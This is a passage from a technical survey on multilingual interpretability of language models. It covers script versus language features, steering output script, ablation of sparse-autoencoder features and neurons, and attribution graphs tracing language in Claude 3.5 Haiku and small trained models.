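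A larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences from FLORES+ and varied one property at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, averaged over all layers, the results were:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, with script and content fixed (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
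| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including content | 0.13 |

The order was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, but the overlaps were lower (0.48 for a change of script). So most active features stay active when the script changes, at least for Serbian.

Features depend more on script near the model's output. Karne selected features labeled with a topic, such as "political leaders", that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence. At layer 16 of 62, these features were inactive on the Serbian version 20.8 percent of the time in Latin script and 21.3 percent in Cyrillic. At layer 53, the rates were 25.6 percent in Latin and 34.6 percent in Cyrillic. Karne suspects that the models were trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic, because most Serbian text on the web is in Latin script.

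### Why both results can be true

Verma and colleagues found low overlap between scripts when they compared only units that a selection rule had assigned to a language. Karne found high overlap, but included every active feature, and most of those respond to things like topic or grammar.

In the larger Serbian study, about 22 features were active at the last token in layer 31. Suppose the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence each activate 22 features and have 19 in common. Then $J = 19/(22+22-19) = 0.76$, close to the reported average, even though each version activates three features that the other does not. Earlier studies found only one to four broad features per language in a layer, so all of a language's broad features could change with the script and the total overlap would still be high.

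The results are therefore compatible, but this doesn't prove that Serbian's language features change with the alphabet. The comparison of unrelated sentences suggests that at least some don't. Applying SAE-LAPE to Serbian in both alphabets would answer the question more directly, but neither Verma and colleagues nor Karne did so.

Karne objects that romanized text is largely synthetic, so romanization changes how natural the text is as well as its script. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, cites Chinese as a case where romanization also removes meaning and creates ambiguity. For example, the characters for "is" and "matter" both become "shì". The Chinese experiment therefore doesn't keep the words entirely fixed.

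The Serbian tests examine only the last token, which in most sentences is a full stop and is the same in both alphabets. A feature that responds directly to Cyrillic letters could be active throughout the rest of the sentence but inactive on the full stop, so these tests may underestimate how many features depend on script.

Separate evidence shows that meaning can survive romanization even if the language-associated units change. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, took the internal state of Gemma 2 9B at a Hindi word and inserted it while the model was translating a different word into Italian. When they inserted it at early enough layers, the model tended to produce the Italian for the Hindi word. The results were almost identical whether the Hindi word was written in Devanagari or Latin letters, and the same held when they averaged over several Indian languages.

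### Changing the script while the model writes

A model can also have a signal for script that is partly separate from its signal for language. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, looked for one in two Llama 3.1 models and two Aya Expanse models, which Cohere built for multilingual use. They used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in Latin letters. For each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average activation on native text from the average on romanized text and scaled the result to length 1:

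$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{native}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{native}} \rVert}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ at every layer pushes the model's output toward Latin letters, and subtracting it pushes the output toward the native script. In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate multiple was usually enough to change the script in either direction. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the steered model gave sensible advice in Hindi written in Latin letters.

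They also averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the result to other languages. It usually changed Cyrillic, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. Applied in the opposite direction, it sometimes moved Polish toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai script and French toward Arabic script. The vector seems to encode a general contrast between Latin and non-Latin writing, and something else determines which non-Latin script appears. The researchers identified only the script in this test, so the "Indonesian" output in Thai letters may have been Thai.

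They then looked for the attention heads responsible. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B romanized Hindi prompts, but replaced the outputs of five late heads with those from runs on the same prompts in Devanagari. Doing this at every step produced answers in Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Doing it only at the first generated token worked for 36 percent. Replacing only the top three heads, or five random ones, had no effect.

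The same five heads switched the output from Devanagari to Latin letters less reliably, in 77 percent of cases. When the researchers set the top ten heads to zero, 20 percent of native-script answers switched to Latin letters, but no romanized answers switched to the native script. They conclude that a small group of heads produces non-Latin scripts, while Latin script is the default and comes from many weaker contributions.

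Saji and colleagues had found a related sign of this default. They applied the model's output weights to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which token each layer would predict. In six of seven non-Latin languages, all but Chinese, pieces of the romanized word sometimes appeared in late layers before the word in its native script. This happened in up to about 20 percent of cases for the last piece of a word and at most 1 percent for the first, so it doesn't show that the model always goes through a romanized form.

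The heads that Gurgurov and colleagues identified on Arabic also changed the script of Russian and Greek, which suggests that they control script in general. But changing the script doesn't always preserve the language. In one published example, Llama 3.1 8B answers a Marathi prompt in Marathi, but when the intervention switches the output to Latin letters, the story is essentially in Hindi. The unmodified model also answers the romanized version of a similar Marathi prompt in Hindi, and switching that answer to Devanagari turns it into Marathi. Hindi and Marathi normally share a script, so the model seems to confuse them when it writes in Latin letters.

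### What a language-specific unit can be specific to

A unit that stops responding when the script changes may not be a script detector. Russian and Bulgarian both use Cyrillic, so a unit that detected Cyrillic letters would respond to both, and the selection rules would normally assign it to both. A unit assigned only to Russian must respond to something narrower, which could be Russian vocabulary or letters such as "ы" that Bulgarian doesn't use. If that unit also stops responding when the script changes, "Russian in Cyrillic" describes it better than "Russian" or "Cyrillic".

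The evidence that units detect language and not just script is weakest for languages that don't share their script with another language. A Thai or Korean unit may detect only the script, and this is no less likely for a sparse autoencoder feature than for a neuron found with LAPE. French and Spanish units must detect more than the script, because they distinguish languages that share an alphabet. They could still rely on typical spellings, but Deng and colleagues' experiment with foreign nouns showed that some language features also depend on the preceding words.

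"Language identity" is therefore too strong a term for most of the units in both kinds of study, unless a test on the same language in another script supports it. The distinction matters in practice because many people write Hindi and other languages online in Latin letters, often mixed with English, as Jayakumar and colleagues describe. A tool that detects Hindi using neurons or features tied to Devanagari could miss much of that text.

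## Removing a language from the model: ablating features and ablating neurons

A unit may respond to a language, or only to its script, without affecting the model's predictions. Removing the unit tests whether it affects them, but "removing" can mean at least three operations, which damage the model differently.

### Three ways to remove a unit

The simplest operation is to set a neuron's activation to zero. The output $y$ of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron, so this deletes exactly one term:

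$$y' = y - a_i\, w^{\text{down}}_i.$$

The second operation subtracts a feature's decoded contribution, which is its activation at that token times its direction:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Where the feature is off, $f_j(x)$ is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. The subtraction is applied to the activation itself, not to the autoencoder's reconstruction, so anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is left unchanged.

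Directional ablation, the third operation, removes the activation's whole component along the feature's direction. With $\hat d$ as that direction scaled to length 1,

$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d^{\top} x).$$

This formula does not use the encoder, so the edit affects every token with a component along $\hat d$, even if the feature is off on that token.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations of (1, 0) on French text, (0.71, 0.71) on Spanish and (0, 1) on Italian. Suppose also that an autoencoder has learned one feature for each language, with those three vectors as its directions. The operations then give:

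| Operation | French | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Directional ablation of Spanish | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Subtract the Spanish feature's contribution | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Zeroing neuron 1 erases French and reduces Spanish to a weaker version of Italian. Directional ablation of the Spanish direction erases Spanish but also damages French and Italian. The French vector has a component of 0.71 along the Spanish direction, so the edit subtracts $0.71 \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0.5, 0.5)$ from the French vector. The edit makes the French and Italian vectors, which were perpendicular, point in exactly opposite directions.

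Only the subtraction leaves French and Italian unchanged, and only because the encoder keeps the Spanish feature off on French text, which requires a threshold between 0.71 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature would be active on French with a value of 0.71, and subtracting its contribution would give (0.5, −0.5), the same as directional ablation. So in this example the advantage of features comes from the encoder's threshold as much as from the directions, and directional ablation loses that advantage. Directional ablation usually changes other languages less in a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions and so can hold many nearly perpendicular directions. The effect is most likely to matter for related languages.

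### Removing two features at once

Deng and colleagues applied directional ablation to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they took the two features with the highest $\nu$ in a layer, removed both directions in that layer, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss. The loss rose far more on the target language than on the others, though the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. They did not run a matching test on neurons, so the result does not show whether removing features does less damage to other languages than removing neurons.

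Deng and colleagues also removed the top two French features separately and together. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both raised the loss on French text by much more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects. The effect on Japanese was close to zero in every layer, but the effect on Spanish was large in some layers because French and Spanish share one of the features there. They report similar results for Spanish and Thai features and for the other two models, and call the features synergistic.

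This can happen even if the two features don't interact. Suppose the model favors continuing in French over English by a margin $m$, and the part of the loss that comes from assigning probability to the wrong language is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Normally $m$ is 4, and each French feature contributes 3 to it.

| Features removed | Margin $m$ | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.02 | |
| One | 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
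| Both | −2 | 2.13 | 2.11 |

Removing both French features raises the loss 3.6 times as much as the sum of the increases from removing each alone, although their contributions to the margin add up. With only one removed, the model still assigns fairly high confidence to French. On Japanese text, the French features contribute almost nothing to the margin, so removing them leaves the model in the range where the loss barely changes with the margin.

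The same curve complicates any comparison of leakage. As an edit gets stronger, damage to the target language can accelerate while damage elsewhere grows slowly, so a strong edit can seem more selective than a weak one even if both change the same units.

### The same test on Llama 3.1 8B, and English again

Wong and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with features selected by LangFIR, again removing two per layer. The loss rose substantially for the target language and barely changed for the others, and the increases were generally larger in later layers. The two selection methods are quite different, yet removing the features chosen by either one harmed mainly the target language, which is good evidence for the effect.

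English was the exception, as removing its top two features barely changed the loss in most layers. Wong and colleagues again suspect that English is entangled with general concepts, this time across so many features that removing two has little effect. But LangFIR's filter may also have discarded the useful English features.

In the same model, removing the English neurons that the overlap method selected worked better than removing features and clearly damaged English. This shows that Llama 3.1 8B has something specific to English that an edit can damage, and that two features per layer fail to capture it. It doesn't show that neurons isolate English better, because the experiment removed a whole set of neurons rather than two units per layer.

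### Features and neurons at the same scaling factor

The most direct comparison comes from Andrylie and colleagues, who edited features and neurons in the same MLP blocks of the same models and measured perplexity in all 15 of their languages after each edit. They edited all of a language's features at once, in every layer. For each feature they added

$$\alpha\, z^{\max}_j d_j$$

to the block's output at every token, where $z^{\max}_j$ is the feature's highest activation in their corpus. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the language and a positive one amplifies it. For neurons they used the same formula with the neuron's highest activation and its output direction.

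This suppression isn't ablation in any of the three senses above. If a French feature has a maximum activation of 20, setting $\alpha = -0.1$ subtracts 2 units of its direction at every token. A French token where the feature's activation is 5 is left with 3, so it keeps much of the French signal. An English token where the feature is off ends up at −2, a value the feature never takes on real text. Some of the measured leakage may therefore come from changing tokens that would stay the same if the edit subtracted the feature's actual activation.

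Andrylie and colleagues conclude that suppressing features mostly affects the intended language, and that neurons have a weaker and less isolated effect. Their appendix gives the change in perplexity for every pair of languages. Dividing the average change in the other 14 languages by the change in the target gives a leakage ratio, which is 0 for a perfectly contained edit and 1 for an edit that hurts the average other language as much as the target. These are the figures for seven languages in Llama 3.2 1B at $\alpha = -0.1$:

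| Language suppressed | Features: target | Features: others | Features: leakage | Neurons: target | Neurons: others | Neurons: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.16 | +0.1 | +1.1 | 11 |
| German | +2.1 | +0.8 | 0.39 | +1.8 | +0.8 | 0.44 |
| French | +2.5 | +1.7 | 0.67 | +1.6 | +2.3 | 1.4 |
| Italian | +65.2 | +1.5 | 0.02 | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | +484.0 | +4.9 | 0.01 | +4.0 | +0.9 | 0.23 |
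| Spanish | +18.5 | +1.5 | 0.08 | +1.7 | +0.8 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | +20.8 | +11.3 | 0.54 | +0.5 | +5.8 | 12 |

Features have the lower ratio in all seven rows, though the gap for German is small, and the neuron ratio for English means little because rounding dominates a change of 0.1. Ablating features therefore does less damage to other languages relative to its effect on the target language. In absolute terms, however, it did more damage to the other languages than ablating neurons did when the target was Italian, Portuguese, Spanish or Hindi.

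Raw perplexity exaggerates some of these differences. The unedited model has a perplexity of 9.9 on Hindi and 61.5 on Turkish, so an increase of 5 is large for Hindi and minor for Turkish. Perplexity is also the exponential of the loss, which inflates the biggest effects. Converting every change to loss gives a fairer ratio:

| Language suppressed | Features: leakage in loss | Neurons: leakage in loss |
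|---|---|---|
| German | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Spanish | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.26 | 3.1 |

The order stays the same, but the advantage of features for Portuguese shrinks from about 23-fold to between four- and fivefold.

The average effect on other languages can also be small when one related language is badly affected. Suppressing the Spanish features raised perplexity by 6.8 on Portuguese, while Turkish was the only other language with a rise of more than 3. The effects of suppressing Russian features are hardly confined to Russian. In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose by 1.0 both on Russian and on average across the other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose by 3.2 on Russian and by 10.4 on Bulgarian. Andrylie and colleagues suspect this is because the two languages share characters, which would mean that some of these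 "Russian" features respond partly to Cyrillic script.

In Gemma 2 2B, the features again had a lower leakage ratio than the neurons for all 15 languages, with a median of 0.04 against 0.28. But suppressing the features again often did more overall damage to the other languages than suppressing the neurons did, in this case for eight of the 15.

As a check, Andrylie and colleagues suppressed features that all 15 languages share. At $\alpha = -0.2$, this raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B by 2 to 8 percent in every language. Frequent activation alone therefore does not explain the concentrated damage from suppressing language-specific features.

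### Whether the features are really cleaner

Edits with the same $\alpha$ can differ in strength. The feature directions in Llama's dictionaries have length 1, while neurons' output vectors can have any length, and the maximum activations are on different scales. The numbers of units also differ. Llama 3.2 1B has 540 language-specific features, while LAPE's usual cut of 1 percent would select about 1,300 neurons, some of which count as specific to several languages. In the same model, ablating the Portuguese features raised Portuguese perplexity 121 times as much as ablating the Portuguese neurons did. Stronger edits can look cleaner, so the difference in strength may explain some of the difference in leakage.

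The appendix allows a rough check. In at least six cases from the two models, the features and the neurons did similar damage to the target language, differing by less than a factor of 1.5:

| Model and language | Target: features | Target: neurons | Leakage: features | Leakage: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, English | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Russian | +3.2 | +2.9 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
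| Gemma 2 2B, Chinese | +18.9 | +14.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Japanese | +14.5 | +10.3 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Japanese | +8.7 | +7.8 | 0.18 | about 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, German | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The features still leak clearly less in five of the six cases, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the German case, little difference remains.

The difference in selection rules is a more serious problem. SAE-LAPE's one-language rule excludes a feature for both Russian and Bulgarian, while LAPE includes a neuron for both in each language's set, so suppressing "the Russian neurons" necessarily damages Bulgarian too.

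The Gemma 2 2B results suggest that this happened on a large scale. English perplexity responds to the neuron edits in one of two ways, depending on the script of the language edited:

| Neurons edited | English when suppressed | English when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Chinese | −2.4 to −1.0 | +4.6 to +6.3 |
| German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish or Vietnamese | +0.5 to +1.0 | +0.1 to +1.4 |

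Apart from Russian and Bulgarian, the seven languages in the first group are at most distantly related. Since ablating their neurons still affects English in such similar ways, the seven sets probably share many neurons, which may be ones that mark text in a non-Latin script. Ablating the features does not show this pattern of similar effects on English.

This weakens the matched cases for Russian, Chinese and Japanese in Gemma 2 2B, since all three languages are in the first group. The Japanese case in Llama 3.2 1B is doubtful for the same reason. Suppressing the Japanese or Hindi neurons there raised English perplexity by at least 3.5, while suppressing the German, French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish ones raised it by less than 1. The remaining matched cases are English, where the effects are small, and German, where leakage is about equal for features and neurons. Neurons can also have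 low leakage when a language has enough of its own. In Gemma 2 2B, leakage was 0.08 for the Turkish neurons and 0.06 for the Vietnamese ones, lower than for the German, Spanish, Korean, Thai, Hindi or Russian features.

The data show that ablating features that belong to one language harms other languages less than ablating neurons that may belong to several. This is a narrower claim than the one usually drawn from the data. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from features being better units and how much comes from the stricter one-language rule used to select them. A simple experiment could separate the two by applying the rule to neurons as well, adjusting both edits until they raise the target language's loss by the same amount, and comparing the harm to other languages. The strict rule might leave some languages with hardly any neurons, which would itself be a point in favour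 of features.

*Neural FOXP2* (2026) promotes Hindi or Spanish by editing a small set of features chosen for the language. A variant that applied a language direction densely, without restricting it to those features, still promoted the language but interfered more with others. This supports the idea that sparse edits have fewer side effects than dense ones, but it doesn't settle whether features are better than neurons, because a small, well-chosen set of neurons is also sparse.

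A fair test would also have to account for the fact that ablating a feature depends on the dictionary it comes from, while zeroing a neuron doesn't. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with images, compares the effect of ablating a feature with the effect of ablating its closest match in a second autoencoder, trained on the same layer from a different random start. The error is the size of the difference between the two effects, divided by the size of the first effect and then squared, so a match with half the effect in the same direction has an error of 0.25. A single match can't reproduce the effect if the second dictionary has split the feature into several. Language features seem vulnerable to this because a broad "French" feature easily loses some of its tokens to narrower ones.

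### What amplification does to other languages

Amplifying a language's units barely changes perplexity on that language, and sometimes improves it slightly, but it can be very disruptive elsewhere. Here features look much worse than neurons. These are the changes in Llama 3.2 1B when Andrylie and colleagues amplified Italian or Portuguese at $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Perplexity measured on | Italian features | Italian neurons | Portuguese features | Portuguese neurons |
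|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.7 | +0.4 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| French | +201.8 | +0.8 | +88.8 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | +113.8 | +1.7 | +322.5 | +2.1 |
| Italian | −0.5 | −0.2 | +140.9 | +0.5 |
| Portuguese | +94.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The gap is even wider in Gemma 2 2B. Amplifying the French features raised Portuguese perplexity by something on the order of 10,000, while amplifying the French neurons raised it by 3.7.

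An edit that makes the model expect Italian should make it worse at predicting French, so this result doesn't count against the features. Prediction worsens most for closely related languages, perhaps because a French sentence is closer than an English one to text that could continue in Italian. On this reading, the large increases in perplexity show that the features push the model strongly toward their language, while the neurons barely do at this scaling factor. Perplexity on existing text doesn't measure whether the model then writes good Italian.

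### Lost ability or a change of language

Suppression raises the same difficulty. A model can assign a low probability to the next French word because it no longer knows French, or because it now expects the text to continue in English. If every token belonged to exactly one language, the loss on a French token would split into two parts:

$$-\ln P(\text{token}) = -\ln P(\text{French}) - \ln P(\text{token} \mid \text{French}).$$

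The first part measures how much probability the model gives to the next word being French, and the second measures how well it predicts which French word comes next. Suppressing the Portuguese features multiplied the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B on Portuguese by about 18. The model could have lost most of its ability to predict Portuguese, but the same increase would result if that ability were intact and the model typically gave only a 1 in 18 chance that the text would continue in Portuguese.

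Perplexity and cross-entropy loss add the two parts together, so they can't distinguish between these cases. The second is quite plausible. When Verma and colleagues changed the Hindi neurons in Llama models, the model often went on in fluent English, so it had switched languages rather than lost fluency in general. Deng and colleagues describe their ablations as removing the model's abilities in one language, but a rise in loss isn't enough to establish that. Recalculating the probabilities using only tokens of the target language could separate the two cases. So could testing whether the edited model still understands that language, for example by having it translate into English.

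Andrylie and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to measuring ability. XWinograd asks which of two candidates a word such as "it" refers to, so guessing gives 50 percent. They suppressed a language's features in Llama 3.2 1B at $\alpha = -0.2$, first in all 16 layers and then only in layers 3 to 13, counting from zero:

| Features suppressed | Accuracy on | Unedited | All layers | Layers 3 to 13 |
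|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | 60.0% | 51.7% | 61.2% |
| Japanese | English | 81.3% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 66.2% | 51.7% | 60.5% |
| Portuguese | English | 81.3% | 51.2% | 79.3% |
| French | French | 65.1% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| French | English | 81.3% | 81.2% | 81.0% |

Suppressing the Japanese features in every layer reduced English accuracy on XWinograd almost to guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the damage being limited to Japanese, especially since half as much suppression had raised English perplexity by only 1.0. XWinograd compares the probabilities of nearly identical sentences, so it may be sensitive to small disturbances that barely affect average perplexity on ordinary text. The damage disappears when the edit skips the first three and last two layers, so the units in those layers are the likely cause.

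The middle-layer results look more like the loss of one language, but they are weak. Accuracy fell by about 6 points in Portuguese (standard error about 3) and about 5 in French (standard error about 5), and it didn't fall at all in Japanese. Andrylie and colleagues consider the middle-layer changes negligible and conclude that these features affect perplexity but don't reliably affect task performance. Mondal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about neurons, although question-answering scores fell sharply in their experiments.

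## Tracing language through circuits in Claude and in small multilingual models

A rise in perplexity can't show whether a model has lost the ability to use French or has only stopped selecting it. If the model determines an answer's language and meaning in separate steps, an edit could change one without changing the other. Checking this requires knowing how units affect one another, which a ranking of selective units doesn't show. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace these effects and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024.

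### From a prompt to a graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, each of which can write to every later layer. A transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly, so they added error nodes for each prompt to hold the difference. They also copied the attention patterns from the original model and kept them fixed. These patterns set how much each token draws on each earlier one.

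With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. Harrasse and colleagues, who use the same method, compute how strongly a feature in layer $a$ drives another in layer $b$ by adding up its influence through each layer it writes to:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_{s=a}^{b} g^{\top} J_s\, f_s.$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector that the first feature writes at layer $s$, $g$ is the direction that the second feature detects, and $J_s$ describes how changing the MLP output where the first feature writes affects the MLP input where the second one reads.

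The full graph is too large to read, so Harrasse and colleagues keep only the features that together account for 80 percent of the effect on the final prediction, and the links that together account for 95 percent of the links' total effect. They then group features with similar meanings by hand.

Suppose a feature that promotes the French word "grand" activates only if its input exceeds 5. On a French prompt, it gets 3 from a feature that detects French and 4 from a feature for largeness. It needs both inputs to activate. A search for units selective for French would probably find the French detector and the "grand" feature. It would miss the largeness feature, which is active in every language, and wouldn't show how the other two are connected.

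### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. Each version asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer.

The three graphs are very similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, and most of these respond to the same concept in many languages. Another group of features tracks which language the text is in. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a Chinese document. Both groups feed into output features that promote a word for "large" in the right language.

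Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs. A feature can therefore be active in every language and still matter to the answer in only one or two.

To test the graphs, the researchers went back to the original model and swapped one group of features at a time:

| Part replaced | Where | Replacement | Answer |
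|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | middle layers, last token | synonym features taken from an English prompt | a synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | the token for "small" | heat features taken from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | first few layers, last token | detection features for a different language | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

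The first two swaps are good evidence of shared meaning features, because features found on an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. This is a stricter test than checking whether a feature activates in all three languages. However, the synonym features had to be set to six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times that activation in all three languages, which suggests that the same mechanism was responsible, but no ordinary text would activate the features so strongly.

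The language swap is the result most relevant to the problem with perplexity. The model still gave the opposite of "small" and only the language changed, so on this prompt the model's choice of language is separate from its knowledge of the answer. The prompt is a single sentence with a one-word answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have continued in the new language for a paragraph.

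The features behind the swap are also narrower than those in the studies of Gemma and Llama. A feature for opening quotation marks in French text is inactive on nearly every French token, so SAE-LAPE would exclude it because it requires features to be active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Harrasse and colleagues found similar features in their own models after quotation marks, but not consistently elsewhere. A model's output language may therefore depend on narrow features that a search for broad ones would miss.

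### English as the default language

The dictionaries for Gemma and Llama had few English features, and those were weak. This may be because shared features favor English. In the graphs for Claude, the shared largeness features often act more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Answers in other languages rely more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

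The English quotation-mark features have a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. They work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would suppress the English word. One quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative link to a feature that makes words for "large" more likely in Romance languages and less likely in other languages, especially English.

If English generally works this way, removing an English feature would do little harm unless something else in the text activated one of those competing features. This would fit the ablations in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the top two English features barely changed the loss in most layers. But one prompt in a different model is weak evidence for how English works in general.

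### Overlap between translations, and the effect of scale

To see whether the sharing extends beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, they recorded which features were active anywhere in each version and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

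Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more across languages. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

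Karne's comparison of Serbian in two alphabets also found more overlap in larger models. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to follow bilingual models through training. The models first learned the two languages separately and then gradually aligned them, mostly in the middle layers. This tendency was stronger in larger models.

The result for Claude is harder to interpret because comparing two models also means comparing two dictionaries. If one dictionary has a single feature for "dog" and the other has separate features for "dog", "chien" and "狗", the first will show more overlap even if the models are identical. The measure also gives a feature active on one token the same weight as one active throughout the paragraph. There are perhaps a handful of broad language features among hundreds that respond to content, so the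 measure gives little information about how a model represents the language itself.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* had already reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) showed that Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B also share representations of grammar across languages. The graphs add to this work by showing how shared features combine with language-specific ones to produce an answer.

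### Models trained on five languages in known proportions

Claude's training mixture isn't public, so its preference for English could come from the amount of English in its training data or from something else. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with 69 million parameters on translated children's stories. They trained a ninth model without English. Every model used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages. They also trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B to check their findings on a model they hadn't built.

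They scored each feature with the same kind of entropy as LAPE, but counted 16-token sequences instead of tokens. A feature counts as active on a sequence if it is active on any of its tokens. They rescaled the score to run from 0, for a feature active in one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five. They averaged the scores over each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. Their main charts use only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly, which lowers the scores but does not change the overall trend.

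In the 12-layer models, the average entropy is fairly low in the early layers, rises sharply in the middle and falls again toward the output. The paper calls this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. The shape hardly depends on the training mixture. Even the model trained without English has it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so languages can share the middle layers without a dominant language for the others to pass through. Llama 3.2 1B follows a similar pattern, but the 4-layer models don't, perhaps because they are too shallow.

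The attribution graphs match these averages for content words. When the model completes "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in any of the five languages, the graph passes through features shared among languages in the model's middle layers. Prepositions and determiners are exceptions. The features that predict "of" after "It was a piece", or the next word after the French "J'ai bu une tasse", are mostly language-specific throughout the graph. This makes sense because the right preposition depends heavily on the language's grammar.

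Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether features that contribute to an answer point toward its English translation in the output weights. They found no systematic preference for English over the answer's own language, even in the model trained on 90 percent English. This differs from what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude, but the studies measured different things. A feature's direction may match the French and English words about equally well, while the English word may still be promoted more once other features have acted.

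### Late features that carry the language

The language-specific features in the early layers of these models often respond to a single token, such as one French word. A few features in the late layers are instead active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in their language. Most of the tokens they miss are near the start of a sequence, where the few letters so far could still be English, French or German.

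These late features get their information almost linearly from token embeddings and early-layer features. This is plausible because the language of a text is easy to read from a model's early activations. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) trained small classifiers to identify the language at each layer of six models. Average accuracy rose by more than 70 points between the embedding layer and the next layer, and in five of the six models a linear classifier did about as well as a nonlinear one.

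English has fewer of these frequent features when it dominates the model's training text, and fewer than other languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Public dictionaries also lack English features, possibly because they were trained on mostly English text and so treated English as a constant. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so the scarcity in their models must have another cause, which may also apply to the dictionaries. The most natural explanation is that a model needs fewer explicit signals for its dominant language, as in the graphs for Claude. However, English was the only dominant language in these experiments, so they can't rule out a cause particular to English.

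The researchers then edited the late features on the prompt about the four seasons, in the model trained on equal amounts of the five languages. They suppressed the features of the prompt's language and added those of another. For a group of features with directions $v(f_1), \dots, v(f_n)$, their edits add

$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

to the residual stream, with $\alpha$ chosen by trying a range of values. The answer in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens. They give no success rate for suppressing a language or for substituting one, so the experiment shows that these features can affect the output language but not how often they do. Choosing $\alpha$ for the best effect also makes a failure less likely to appear among the examples.

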